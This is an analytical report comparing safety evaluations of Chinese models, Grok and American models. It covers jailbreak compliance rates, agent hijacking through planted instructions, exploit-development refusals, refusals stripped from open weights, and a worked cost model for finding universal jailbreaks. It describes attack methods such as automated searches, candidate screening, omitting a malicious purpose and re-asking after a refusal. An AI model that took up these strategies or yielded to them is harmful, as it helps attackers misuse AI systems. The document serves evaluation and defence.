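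Other researchers have found the same pattern with different questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions drawn from Chinese-language news, each asked in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. GPT-4o scored the 7,200 answers, and people checked its scores. R1 produced substantially more propaganda and anti-American bias, and the amount varied with the language of the question. CEIAS, a Central European think tank, asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition and minorities in other countries. DeepSeek switched to Chinese Communist Party messaging in about a quarter of its answers on sensitive topics, even when the question had nothing to do with China.

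CAISI's score measures only part of what people usually mean by censorship. A model that declined to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests would presumably score as well as one that described them accurately, because neither would repeat talking points.

It is less clear whether political narratives belong in a safety evaluation. The harm in this test is that a user gets a slanted answer without knowing it, which is closer to a failure of accuracy than to a failure to refuse, since nobody is trying to misuse or hijack the model. Eric Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, also objects in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the test is one-sided because CAISI didn't test American models for American bias. He argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese views.

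In CAISI's defense, it counted claims it judged inaccurate or misleading, not Chinese views in general, and its instructions were to look for foreign influence. That justifies running the test, but the score isn't a general measure of political reliability, because a model that repeated misleading claims from the US government wouldn't lose points.

Uren (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* that the security company CrowdStrike found R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions subjects that are sensitive to the CCP. If political training can weaken a model's code, it matters even to people who never ask about politics. CAISI's talking-point score doesn't measure that effect, so it is best read separately from the jailbreak and hijacking results. The score is also a poor baseline for later models, because CAISI enlarged the question set for its December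 tests and warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with the old ones.

### Which American models CAISI used as the reference

The headline findings don't all compare the same models, as the table shows.

| Headline finding | DeepSeek model | American reference |
|---|---|---|
| Best American model solves over 20% more software and cyber tasks | V3.1 | Best American model |
| American model costs 35% less for similar performance | V3.1 | GPT-5-mini |
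| DeepSeek agents 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4 |
| 94% against 8% under a jailbreak | R1-0528 | American reference models as a group |

A business can't get all these advantages in one product. A business that chose GPT-5-mini for its price couldn't use the 12-fold figure to judge its risk of hijacking, because that comparison didn't include GPT-5-mini.

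The choice of comparison model matters most for hijacking. CAISI reported only that the open-weight gpt-oss was at least as robust as all the DeepSeek models, a much more modest claim than the one it made about GPT-5 and Opus 4. R1-0528 and gpt-oss could have been about equally easy to hijack, so part of the 12-fold gap may be between open-weight models and the strongest closed ones, whichever country they come from.

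This explanation doesn't account for the jailbreak results. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the malicious requests, while the American models, including gpt-oss, did not. Hartford writes that CAISI should have compared DeepSeek with other open models and would have found weak safeguards in all of them. That overlooks gpt-oss, an open model that CAISI tested. Hartford separately describes gpt-oss as very easy to jailbreak. That may be true for someone with Hartford's experience, but gpt-oss resisted CAISI's technique much better than DeepSeek's models did.

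Hartford has a stronger case on the open models that CAISI left out, such as Meta's Llama and those of the French company Mistral. In Cisco's test, Llama 3.1 405B failed 96% of the time, barely better than R1, so CAISI might have found almost no gap if it had used Llama as the reference. Open release doesn't force a developer to accept a rate of 94%, since OpenAI released an open-weight model that resisted a common jailbreak, but that example doesn't show that American open-weight models are generally safer.

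Hartford also complains that CAISI tested no older American models. Those would probably have narrowed the gap as well, since GPT-4o failed 86% of the time against Cisco's attack. But a comparison with old models would mainly show how far behind DeepSeek was. Age also doesn't explain the gap with the models CAISI did use, since Anthropic released Opus 4 in the same month that DeepSeek released R1-0528.

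### Tests that outsiders can't rerun

NIST says the 19 benchmarks are a mix of public ones and private ones that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies. Hartford calls the private ones "secret benchmarks" and argues that results nobody can reproduce are advocacy rather than science.

Keeping some tests private helps prevent inflated scores. If a benchmark's questions and answers are online, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. CAISI later described two benchmarks in its DeepSeek V4 evaluation as "held-out and uncontaminated" because developers couldn't have trained on them. Similarly, a developer that knows the exact requests in a safety test can train its model to refuse those and little else.

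Because CAISI's test materials are private, outsiders can't check whether its requests were clearly malicious or whether its graders treated every model alike. The best remedy is for other testers to measure the same property with their own materials, and DeepSeek had done so. Its safety report from the same month put unfiltered R1 74 points behind OpenAI's o1 under jailbreaks, while CAISI measured a gap of 86 points. DeepSeek had no reason to exaggerate its own model's weakness. The two tests used different models and jailbreaks, so they don't confirm the gap's exact size, but together they make it unlikely that CAISI's private materials produced it.

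The hijacking result has less independent support. In Zhou and colleagues' prompt injection test, R1's attack success rate was 25 points higher than o3-mini's, but only 2.6 times as high. However, outsiders can rerun tests like CAISI's because CAISI published its additions to AgentDojo in January.

### DeepSeek's weights and DeepSeek's service

Hartford's main accusation is that CAISI mixed up three ways of using DeepSeek. A person can use DeepSeek's own app, download the weights and run them privately, or use them through a hosting company outside China. Only the app sends data to servers in China, yet the evaluation cites download counts while warning about national security.

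CAISI ran its safety tests on downloaded DeepSeek weights, without the filter that had cut R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks to about 4% in DeepSeek's own test. An evaluation of the hosted service might therefore have found a far smaller gap, or none, for that kind of attack. GPT-5 and Opus 4, by contrast, were tested with whatever protections their providers applied. The cleanest comparison of the models themselves is with gpt-oss, because anyone can run its weights in the same way as DeepSeek's.

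CAISI reasonably answers that downloads are a large and growing share of DeepSeek use and that a criminal would choose the version without a filter. DeepSeek's service also may not always block jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test*, a test of the later V4 Pro by the research group FAR.AI, reports attack success rates of 98% to 100% through DeepSeek's official interface.

Hartford suggests that readers run the weights on their own computers, watch the network traffic and see that no data leaves the machine. This is a good reply to the rumour that DeepSeek's weights contain spyware, and Hartford is right that CAISI presented no evidence of any. But the experiment doesn't address hijacking. An agent running on a private computer still needs access to email and files to be useful. If it follows a planted instruction to send a login code to a stranger, the code leaves through the user's own email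 account. This can happen even if the model has no hidden back door.

### A capability lead and a safety lead in one document

NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as a contest between American and "adversary AI". The performance and safety results should be considered separately, because a performance lead can make a safety lead more or less important. Readers could easily miss this distinction and conclude that American models are better at everything.

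The performance gap varied by task. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 40%, according to Ticong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the American models scored between 63% and 67% and V3.1 scored 55%. iHLS reports that the American and DeepSeek models performed about equally on science and general knowledge.

GPT-5 is better at hacking, so a jailbroken GPT-5 would help a criminal more than a jailbroken DeepSeek model would. A rough estimate of the chance of getting useful hacking help is the compliance rate multiplied by the Cybench score. For DeepSeek that is 0.94 × 0.40, or about 38%, and for the American side it is 0.08 × 0.74, or about 6%. DeepSeek's compliance rate is about 12 times as high as the American one, but its estimated chance of giving useful help is only about 6 times as high. The estimate combines R1-0528's compliance with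 V3.1's skill and assumes that a jailbreak leaves a model's abilities intact. On these figures, GPT-5's greater skill offsets only part of its advantage in refusing.

CAISI's hijacking test may be biased in the opposite direction. If DeepSeek's agents tried to carry out the attacker's task but failed more often than GPT-5 and Opus 4 did, the test understated how readily they follow planted instructions.

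## How much of the gap remains in the Chinese models of 2026?

The gap has closed on some tests and remains on others. In July 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Z.ai had released a month earlier, and called its safeguards and security "mixed". GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak, whereas DeepSeek's most secure model of 2025 had complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. No public hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. But it never refused to help develop software exploits, and it answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did.

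CAISI ran the same tests on DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, and both appeared weaker than GLM-5.2 against hijacking and jailbreaks. GLM-5.2's results are therefore the best among the Chinese models CAISI compared and don't represent the others well.

Outside tests matter a great deal for these models because their developers publish so few safety results. Z.ai reported none for GLM-5.2's safeguards or its resistance to hijacking. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers.

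### Hijacking

None of CAISI's 31 public attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2's agent. No American model can beat that 0% attack success rate, so GLM-5.2 has no gap left to close on ready-made attacks. Ten months earlier, CAISI had found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

A model with a small weakness can score zero on a short test. CAISI's four attacker tasks and three hiding places make 12 combinations. If CAISI had scored each combination once, the 95% confidence interval for a score of zero would extend up to about 26%. With ten scenarios per combination, it would extend up to about 3%.

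Public attacks are also the easiest for developers to train against, and attacks tailored to one model can work far better, as CAISI had found with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's automated search for tailored attacks was therefore a harder test of GLM-5.2.

The search tries one candidate attack after another. CAISI recorded the success rate of the best attack so far after each try, and ran the search five times to reduce the effect of chance. The success rate rises later for a more resistant model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more tries than the other open-weight models but fewer than the American closed models. So a gap remains against an attacker who keeps trying, although this evidence is narrower than the public-attack result because the search covered only one attacker task in one hiding place.

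Open weights make the remaining gap more serious. Someone who wants to hijack agents built on GLM-5.2 can download the model and run a search like CAISI's in private for as long as they like, then use the resulting attack on other people's agents. With a closed model, the attacker has to run the search on the developer's service, where the developer can notice the attempts and block the account.

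### Openly malicious requests

CAISI's 30 hacking requests covered planning attacks, writing exploits and malicious payloads, sabotage, and evading common defences. GLM-5.2 fully complied with what CAISI describes as a low percentage of them, with or without a jailbreak. Even if it refused only just over half, its compliance rate would be more than 40 points below the 94% CAISI measured for DeepSeek's R1-0528. The 2025 request set used for R1-0528 also covered biology and other kinds of cybercrime, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

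The jailbreak part of the test was also harder than the one DeepSeek had failed, because CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks on each model instead of one common technique. Choosing the best of 30 tends to exaggerate a model's weakness. If every jailbreak had a true success rate of 10%, and CAISI picked the best one using the same 30 requests it reported on, that jailbreak would typically succeed on about seven requests, or 23%, by luck alone. A low rate after this selection is good evidence that the refusals are fairly robust to public jailbreaks.

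Answers also lose detail under the best jailbreak, which limits what an attacker would gain. But CAISI measured detail only by checking answers for keywords specific to each question, and an answer can contain all the keywords and still be wrong.

In its written findings, CAISI claims an American lead on biology questions but not on these hacking requests. GLM-5.2 did far better than DeepSeek did in 2025, but it is less clear whether it fully matched the American models.

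### Exploit development

An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make the software do something it shouldn't, such as run an attacker's code. To test whether models would help build one, CAISI used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Each task gives the model a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and the patch that fixes the flaw. The model must build the most powerful exploit it can.

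CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or a filter blocked it. GLM-5.2 never refused in ten tasks, but that is a small sample, and a model that refused 30% of such tasks could still get through ten without refusing. Other testers also saw few or no refusals. GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, but UK AISI got past those refusals by asking again a few times.

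GLM-5.2 probably behaved differently on CAISI's two hacking tests because the 30 malicious requests stated a bad purpose and the exploit tasks didn't. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent help with offensive work "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". An attacker could therefore get help by leaving out the reason for asking.

It is debatable how much of this counts as a safety failure. Security researchers write exploits to prove that a flaw is serious, and a model that refuses every such task is less useful to them. The exploit tasks are better evidence of which requests a developer has chosen to refuse than of whether its refusals work, and Z.ai seems to have based that choice on the user's stated intent.

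GLM-5.2 was also less skilled at these tasks than the strongest American models. It received 21% of the available credit on the full benchmark, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8, all three tested with their system-level safeguards switched off.

### Biology

On sensitive biology questions, GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models, with and without a jailbreak, and gave more detailed answers. CAISI describes its compliance rate as "much higher" than theirs but lower than those of the other Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

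CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much detail they gave, but not whether the answers were right. A model that confidently gave wrong instructions would look as dangerous as one that gave correct ones. Wrong answers probably don't explain much of the gap, because GLM-5.2 scored 91% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. That is the same as Opus 4.8 and four points below GPT-5.5.

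Some of the American lead on biology may come from the developers' filters, including any built for particular subjects, which CAISI left on.

### Kimi K3's safeguards and its skill

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and before it had published the weights. The two agencies found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive cyber operations, and that K3 was well behind the best American models at both.

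For the second finding, the agencies used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models step 28.5. On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in 41 tasks, while the strongest models achieved it in 20 of 41 on average. (CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 21% on the same benchmark, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.)

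The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports K3's lag and suggests that distillation may explain it. The lag is in skill, not safety, and a less skilled model is less dangerous when misused. The safeguards finding, however, is a reason to consider K3 more dangerous, because K3 makes whatever skill it has available to anyone who asks.

The skill scores also depend on the models not refusing, because a model that turned down the task would have reached step 0 whatever its ability. To avoid this, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American closed models, which members of the public can't do. The figure of 28.5 is therefore an estimate of what those models can do without those safeguards, and members of the public might get much less.

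The assessment doesn't measure a gap in safeguards because the American models were tested with theirs off. K3 didn't refuse, but the agencies didn't report how often the American models would have refused with their normal protections on. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* is one of the few accounts that reports the two findings separately and mentions that the American safeguards were off.

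K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. The closed models would be much more useful to an attacker if their safeguards stopped nothing, but by a rough calculation K3 would be more useful if those safeguards let through fewer than about one attempt in six or seven. One success in ten is weak evidence, since K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so these rates would not carry over directly to attacks on a real company.

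### CAISI's reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published two other reports on Chinese models between its DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 and its assessment of GLM-5.2. Neither reported a test of safeguards or hijacking.

CAISI's December 2025 report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered capability, censorship and adoption. CAISI found it the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's enlarged question set, compared with 7% in English. The Chinese figure was roughly the same as R1-0528's. A month after its release, K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek-R1 had at the same age.

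The report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, covered capability and cost. CAISI (2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It did this by treating the models as students and the benchmark questions as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

CAISI fitted these values to the results and converted ability to a scale on which each 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds (10^(460/400)), so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

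In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI included tests that developers couldn't have trained on, and on those V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked out the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

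The eight-month lag is an average over many kinds of work. For hacking alone, UK AISI put GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for the open-weight models it had tested during most of 2025. At advertised prices, one full run at The Last Ones cost about $1.19 with V4 Pro and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with either Opus model. But V4 Pro didn't get as far on that network as the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated attempts may not help much with a step that is beyond the model's ability.

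The most direct evidence on V4 Pro's safeguards is FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of May 2026, in which the model refused every direct harmful request but almost none under jailbreaks. Testing with direct requests alone would have made the model appear safe.

### GLM-5.3 and the autumn releases

On 17 September 2026, CAISI published an assessment of the cyber capabilities of another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports that CAISI found it to be the most capable open-weight model yet for cyber tasks and about four months behind leading American systems.

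Z.ai had delayed the release by two weeks for more safety testing. According to Baptista and Chen, the company said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is certain to be included in the downloaded weights. Z.ai presented the release as a help to defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports the company's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

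The most detailed results on GLM-5.3's safeguards come from Anthropic, a competitor. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 as released refused about as often as Anthropic's own models when it wasn't attacked. A deceptive prompt raised the success rate to 64%, and a more technical attack raised it to 92%. Anthropic also altered a copy of the weights to remove the refusals, and that copy refused 6% of the time.

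Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and it chose the attacks. But its findings match FAR.AI's on V4 Pro, where direct requests failed and jailbreaks nearly always worked. They fit less well with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 held up against public jailbreaks. GLM-5.3 may have weaker refusals than GLM-5.2, but more likely, Anthropic's attacks were better suited to the model than the ready-made ones CAISI collected. If so, CAISI's low success rates for GLM-5.2 apply to attackers who copy jailbreaks from the internet, and slightly more determined attackers would succeed more often.

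Weak safeguards matter more in GLM-5.3 because it can build browser exploits. In Anthropic's tests on Chrome, it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gives only to selected organisations, did so in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some Chinese developers have since reduced their models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, rather than training them to refuse more reliably. In November 2026, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Moonshot had reduced the offensive cyber ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Tencent that of Hy4. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. A month earlier, the Chinese government had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure.

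Leaving offensive material out of training has an advantage over refusal training for an open-weight model. Anyone with the weights can strip out refusals, as Anthropic did, but they would have to teach the model a skill it never learned, which takes data and expertise. Xiaojian Li, the founder of Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this approach was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". Tests that count refusals may miss the change. K3.1 Pro could attempt every attack that K3 attempted and still be safer because it fails more often.

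### Where the gap closed

The table shows results for the four Chinese models with the most evidence from 2026. The testers used different attacks, so the percentages in a row aren't directly comparable. A dash means none of the tests described above covers that case. The last column is a judgement about the gap with American models that have their usual safeguards.

| Type of test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Gap with American models |
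|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful requests, no jailbreak | Refused all | Refused most | – | Refused about as often as Claude | Mostly closed |
| Harmful requests under a jailbreak | 98–100% ASR | Refused most | – | 64–100% ASR | Much smaller for GLM-5.2, open for the others tested |
| Hijacking with public attacks | Weaker than GLM-5.2 | 0% ASR | – | – | Closed for GLM-5.2 |
| Hijacking with an automated search | Weaker than GLM-5.2 | Held out for less long than American models | – | – | Smaller for GLM-5.2, still open |
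| Exploit development and other offensive tasks | Occasional refusals, overcome by asking again | Refused 0 of 10 | Safeguards didn't stop attempts | Refused none | Probably open, though the tests give few American rates |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than GLM-5.2 | Answered much more than American models | – | – | Open |

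## Is xAI's Grok less safe than models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?

In mid-2026 Grok was much easier to jailbreak than the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also easier to jailbreak than Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by a smaller margin, and Gemini did badly too. Results for later Grok versions look better, though many come from xAI itself.

These comparisons are fairer than CAISI's comparisons of Chinese and American models. The Grok models tested, like GPT, Claude and Gemini, run only on their developers' servers, so testers used all of them as customers would, with whatever filters each company runs.

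### Grok 4 in July 2025

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Within days, outside testers published their own.

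The most widely reported test came from SplxAI, a company that sells security testing. For *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), SplxAI ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. Grok 4 had no system prompt in the first round, a short set of rules for a finance chatbot in the second, and in the third a version of those rules that SplxAI's own software had rewritten to block the attacks that got through. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. "Business" measures whether the chatbot sticks to its job.

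| Model and system prompt | Security | Safety | Business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, none | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o, none | 33.78 | 18.04 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4, basic | 90.74 | 98.81 | 86.18 |
| Grok 4, hardened | 93.60 | 100.00 | 98.20 |

Without a system prompt, Grok 4 resisted almost none of the attacks in SplxAI's test. GPT-4o, which had been on the market for more than a year, also did badly. SplxAI named Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among Grok 4's direct rivals but published no scores for either, so the test doesn't show how far Grok 4 trailed the best models at the time.

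The two lower rows show that Grok 4 could refuse but mostly didn't unless a developer told it to, so the protection depends on who writes the system prompt. A bank that puts Grok 4 in its customer chatbot can write a good prompt and get scores around the 90s, but a criminal with an ordinary developer account can leave the prompt blank and get scores around zero. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* focuses on legitimate deployments like the bank's, and notes that xAI announced a version of Grok for the US government on the day SplxAI published its results.

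SplxAI gave no scores for GPT-4o with a system prompt, but it tested OpenAI's models again a month later, when GPT-5 came out. United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release* reports safety scores of 97% for GPT-4o and 55% for GPT-5, both with hardened prompts. If SplxAI used the same attacks and scoring in both months, a well-instructed Grok 4 was about as safe as GPT-4o and considerably safer than GPT-5.

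Holistic AI, which sells AI governance software, tested Grok 4 through the model's public API with 100 prompts in each of three categories, and its staff marked every response by hand. In Holistic AI's *Proactive AI Governance Could've Helped the Grok 4 Launch*, Grok 4 gave unsafe responses to 90% of jailbreaks, 15% of overtly malicious requests and 11% of milder harmful ones. The 95% confidence intervals are about 83–94%, 9–23% and 6–19%, so the last two rates are statistically indistinguishable, but jailbreaks clearly worked far better than plain requests. Holistic AI writes that Grok 4 did significantly worse than leading models, but its written results include no rates for them. One of its researchers told SiliconANGLE (*Holistic AI report*, 2025) that the industry's problems went beyond Grok.

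In an informal test just after launch, one user got instructions for making chemical weapons and drugs without a jailbreak. This is hard to reconcile with Holistic AI's finding that Grok 4 handled 85% of overtly malicious requests safely, unless the user found subjects or phrasings that Holistic AI's 100 prompts missed.

OECD's *Grok-4 AI Jailbroken Within 48 Hours Using Combined Attack Methods* (2025) records another early failure, but a quick jailbreak is weak evidence of a gap between companies, since GPT-5 was also jailbroken soon after its release.

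### xAI's own account

Six weeks after the launch, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), whose figures differ sharply from other results for the model. xAI wrote thousands of requests that showed clear criminal intent, in six languages, and used another model to judge the responses. The share that Grok 4 answered rounded to 0.00, and it was at most 0.01 with jailbreaks added. On AgentDojo, the hijacking test that CAISI later adapted, attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

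The weakest result was on AgentHarm, a public set of malicious multi-step tasks for AI agents. Grok 4 complied with 14% of them without a jailbreak. This was noticeably worse than its performance on requests for harmful text, where it looked nearly perfect.

xAI measured these rates with a refusal policy in the system prompt and a warning about jailbreaks, which is roughly what SplxAI had recommended. xAI also ran filters that rejected requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. It doesn't date these changes or give rates without the policy, saying only that the policy greatly reduces harmful responses. The fall from Holistic AI's 90% to xAI's 1% therefore has at least two possible causes, better safeguards and easier jailbreaks, and the published figures can't separate them.

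Grok 4's safeguards mattered because, without them, the model scored 60% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 22% for human experts.

Later versions relied less on the system prompt. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company trained that model on examples of good responses to both harmful and harmless requests. For the next version, xAI added reinforcement learning on both kinds of request to help the model tell them apart, according to its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). Safety instructions in a system prompt are easier to bypass than training, because an attacker who writes the prompt can simply omit them. But xAI kept using a refusal test on which Grok 4 had already scored 0.00, the best possible score, so the test could reveal a decline but not an improvement.

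### What an attacker would have to spend

FAR.AI ran the best comparison of Grok with the three incumbents in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one attack that works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a subject area. Unlike an attack success rate, this cost reflects how rare working attacks are, which matters to an attacker who needs only one.

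The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and an experienced tester built the other 500. The harmful requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. Each area had 72 requests. Half were technical questions whose answers are dangerous whatever the asker's motive, and half had an openly harmful aim.

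Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on eight requests per area. If an attack worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72.

| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
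|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one area, compared with 6% of the random ones. An attacker with some experience would therefore need little searching to find a universal attack.

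Without a jailbreak, the four models were much closer. The team asked each of the 360 questions ten times and counted a model as compliant if it gave a harmful answer even once. Grok 4.5 complied on 15 questions, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol on one each, and Claude Fable 5 on none. All 15 of Grok's failures were on the technical questions rather than the openly harmful ones. GLM-5.2 similarly refused openly malicious hacking requests but helped with exploit development.

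The $58 is an average: the money spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also give a fuller estimate for an attacker who tests candidates one by one and stops at the first success:

cost = (price per attempt) × (attempts per candidate) × (candidates tried per success) × (correction for near-duplicates)

This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least four. Candidates that pass are tested on 103 requests in total, enough to tell a 75% success rate from an 85% one with reasonable confidence. In a hypothetical case, if each attempt costs 5 cents and one candidate in ten passes the first screen, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate, which costs about 88 cents. If one candidate in 50 is universal, the expected cost of finding one is about $44. The cost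 is higher when the successful attacks are variations on one idea, because the attacker then has fewer separate chances of success.

| Area | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Hacking | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |
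| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a more than hundredfold spread in the cost of breaking different models. On the fuller estimate, Grok 4.5 was at least 139 times cheaper to break than the two strongest models on chemical weapons and at least 69 times cheaper on hacking, so the claim holds for chemical weapons but is unproven for hacking. Dividing $14,000 by $58 gives about 240, but that seems to compare a simple average with a bound from the fuller method. The post also gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 on hacking, while the fuller estimate is $206.

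Finding an attack that drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in at least one area tested cost $58. The post wrongly describes the attack as working in every area, since the technical report has no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and exclude the labour of building it, so they are not market prices. They also depend on the attacker's method. If the attacker skips the eight-request screen, the estimate for Grok 4.5 rises to between $719 and $954, and the estimate for Gemini on hacking reaches $6,200. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the team tried, so it is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

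### When the search finds nothing

The "over $14,200" figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reflects how hard FAR.AI searched and is not a measurement of those models. Grok 4.5 has the same figure in biology.

If three in every 1,000 random attacks were universal against a model, a search of 1,000 would miss them all only about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When a search of that size finds none, the true share is therefore probably below 0.3%, and an attacker would have to try more than 333 candidates on average to find one. Timm and colleagues convert a limit of this kind into a dollar cost. That cost is an average, though, and at a share of 0.3% an attacker would have about a one in four chance of succeeding within the first 100 candidates, for less than a third of the expected cost.

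The bound also covers only attacks from FAR.AI's pool, which were all fixed in advance. The team left out methods that adjust the attack based on the model's responses until one succeeds, because these cost far more to run. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. The omission could matter a great deal, since attacks tailored to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had worked far better on it than existing ones.

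The table can also show a zero when an attack worked on some requests. An attack that got harmful answers to 70% of the requests in an area would miss the 75% cutoff and not be counted.

The grader probably made the weak models look slightly better than they were. Timm and colleagues compared its decisions with human judgements on 600 responses and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If it missed harmful responses at that rate throughout, an attack that truly worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal.

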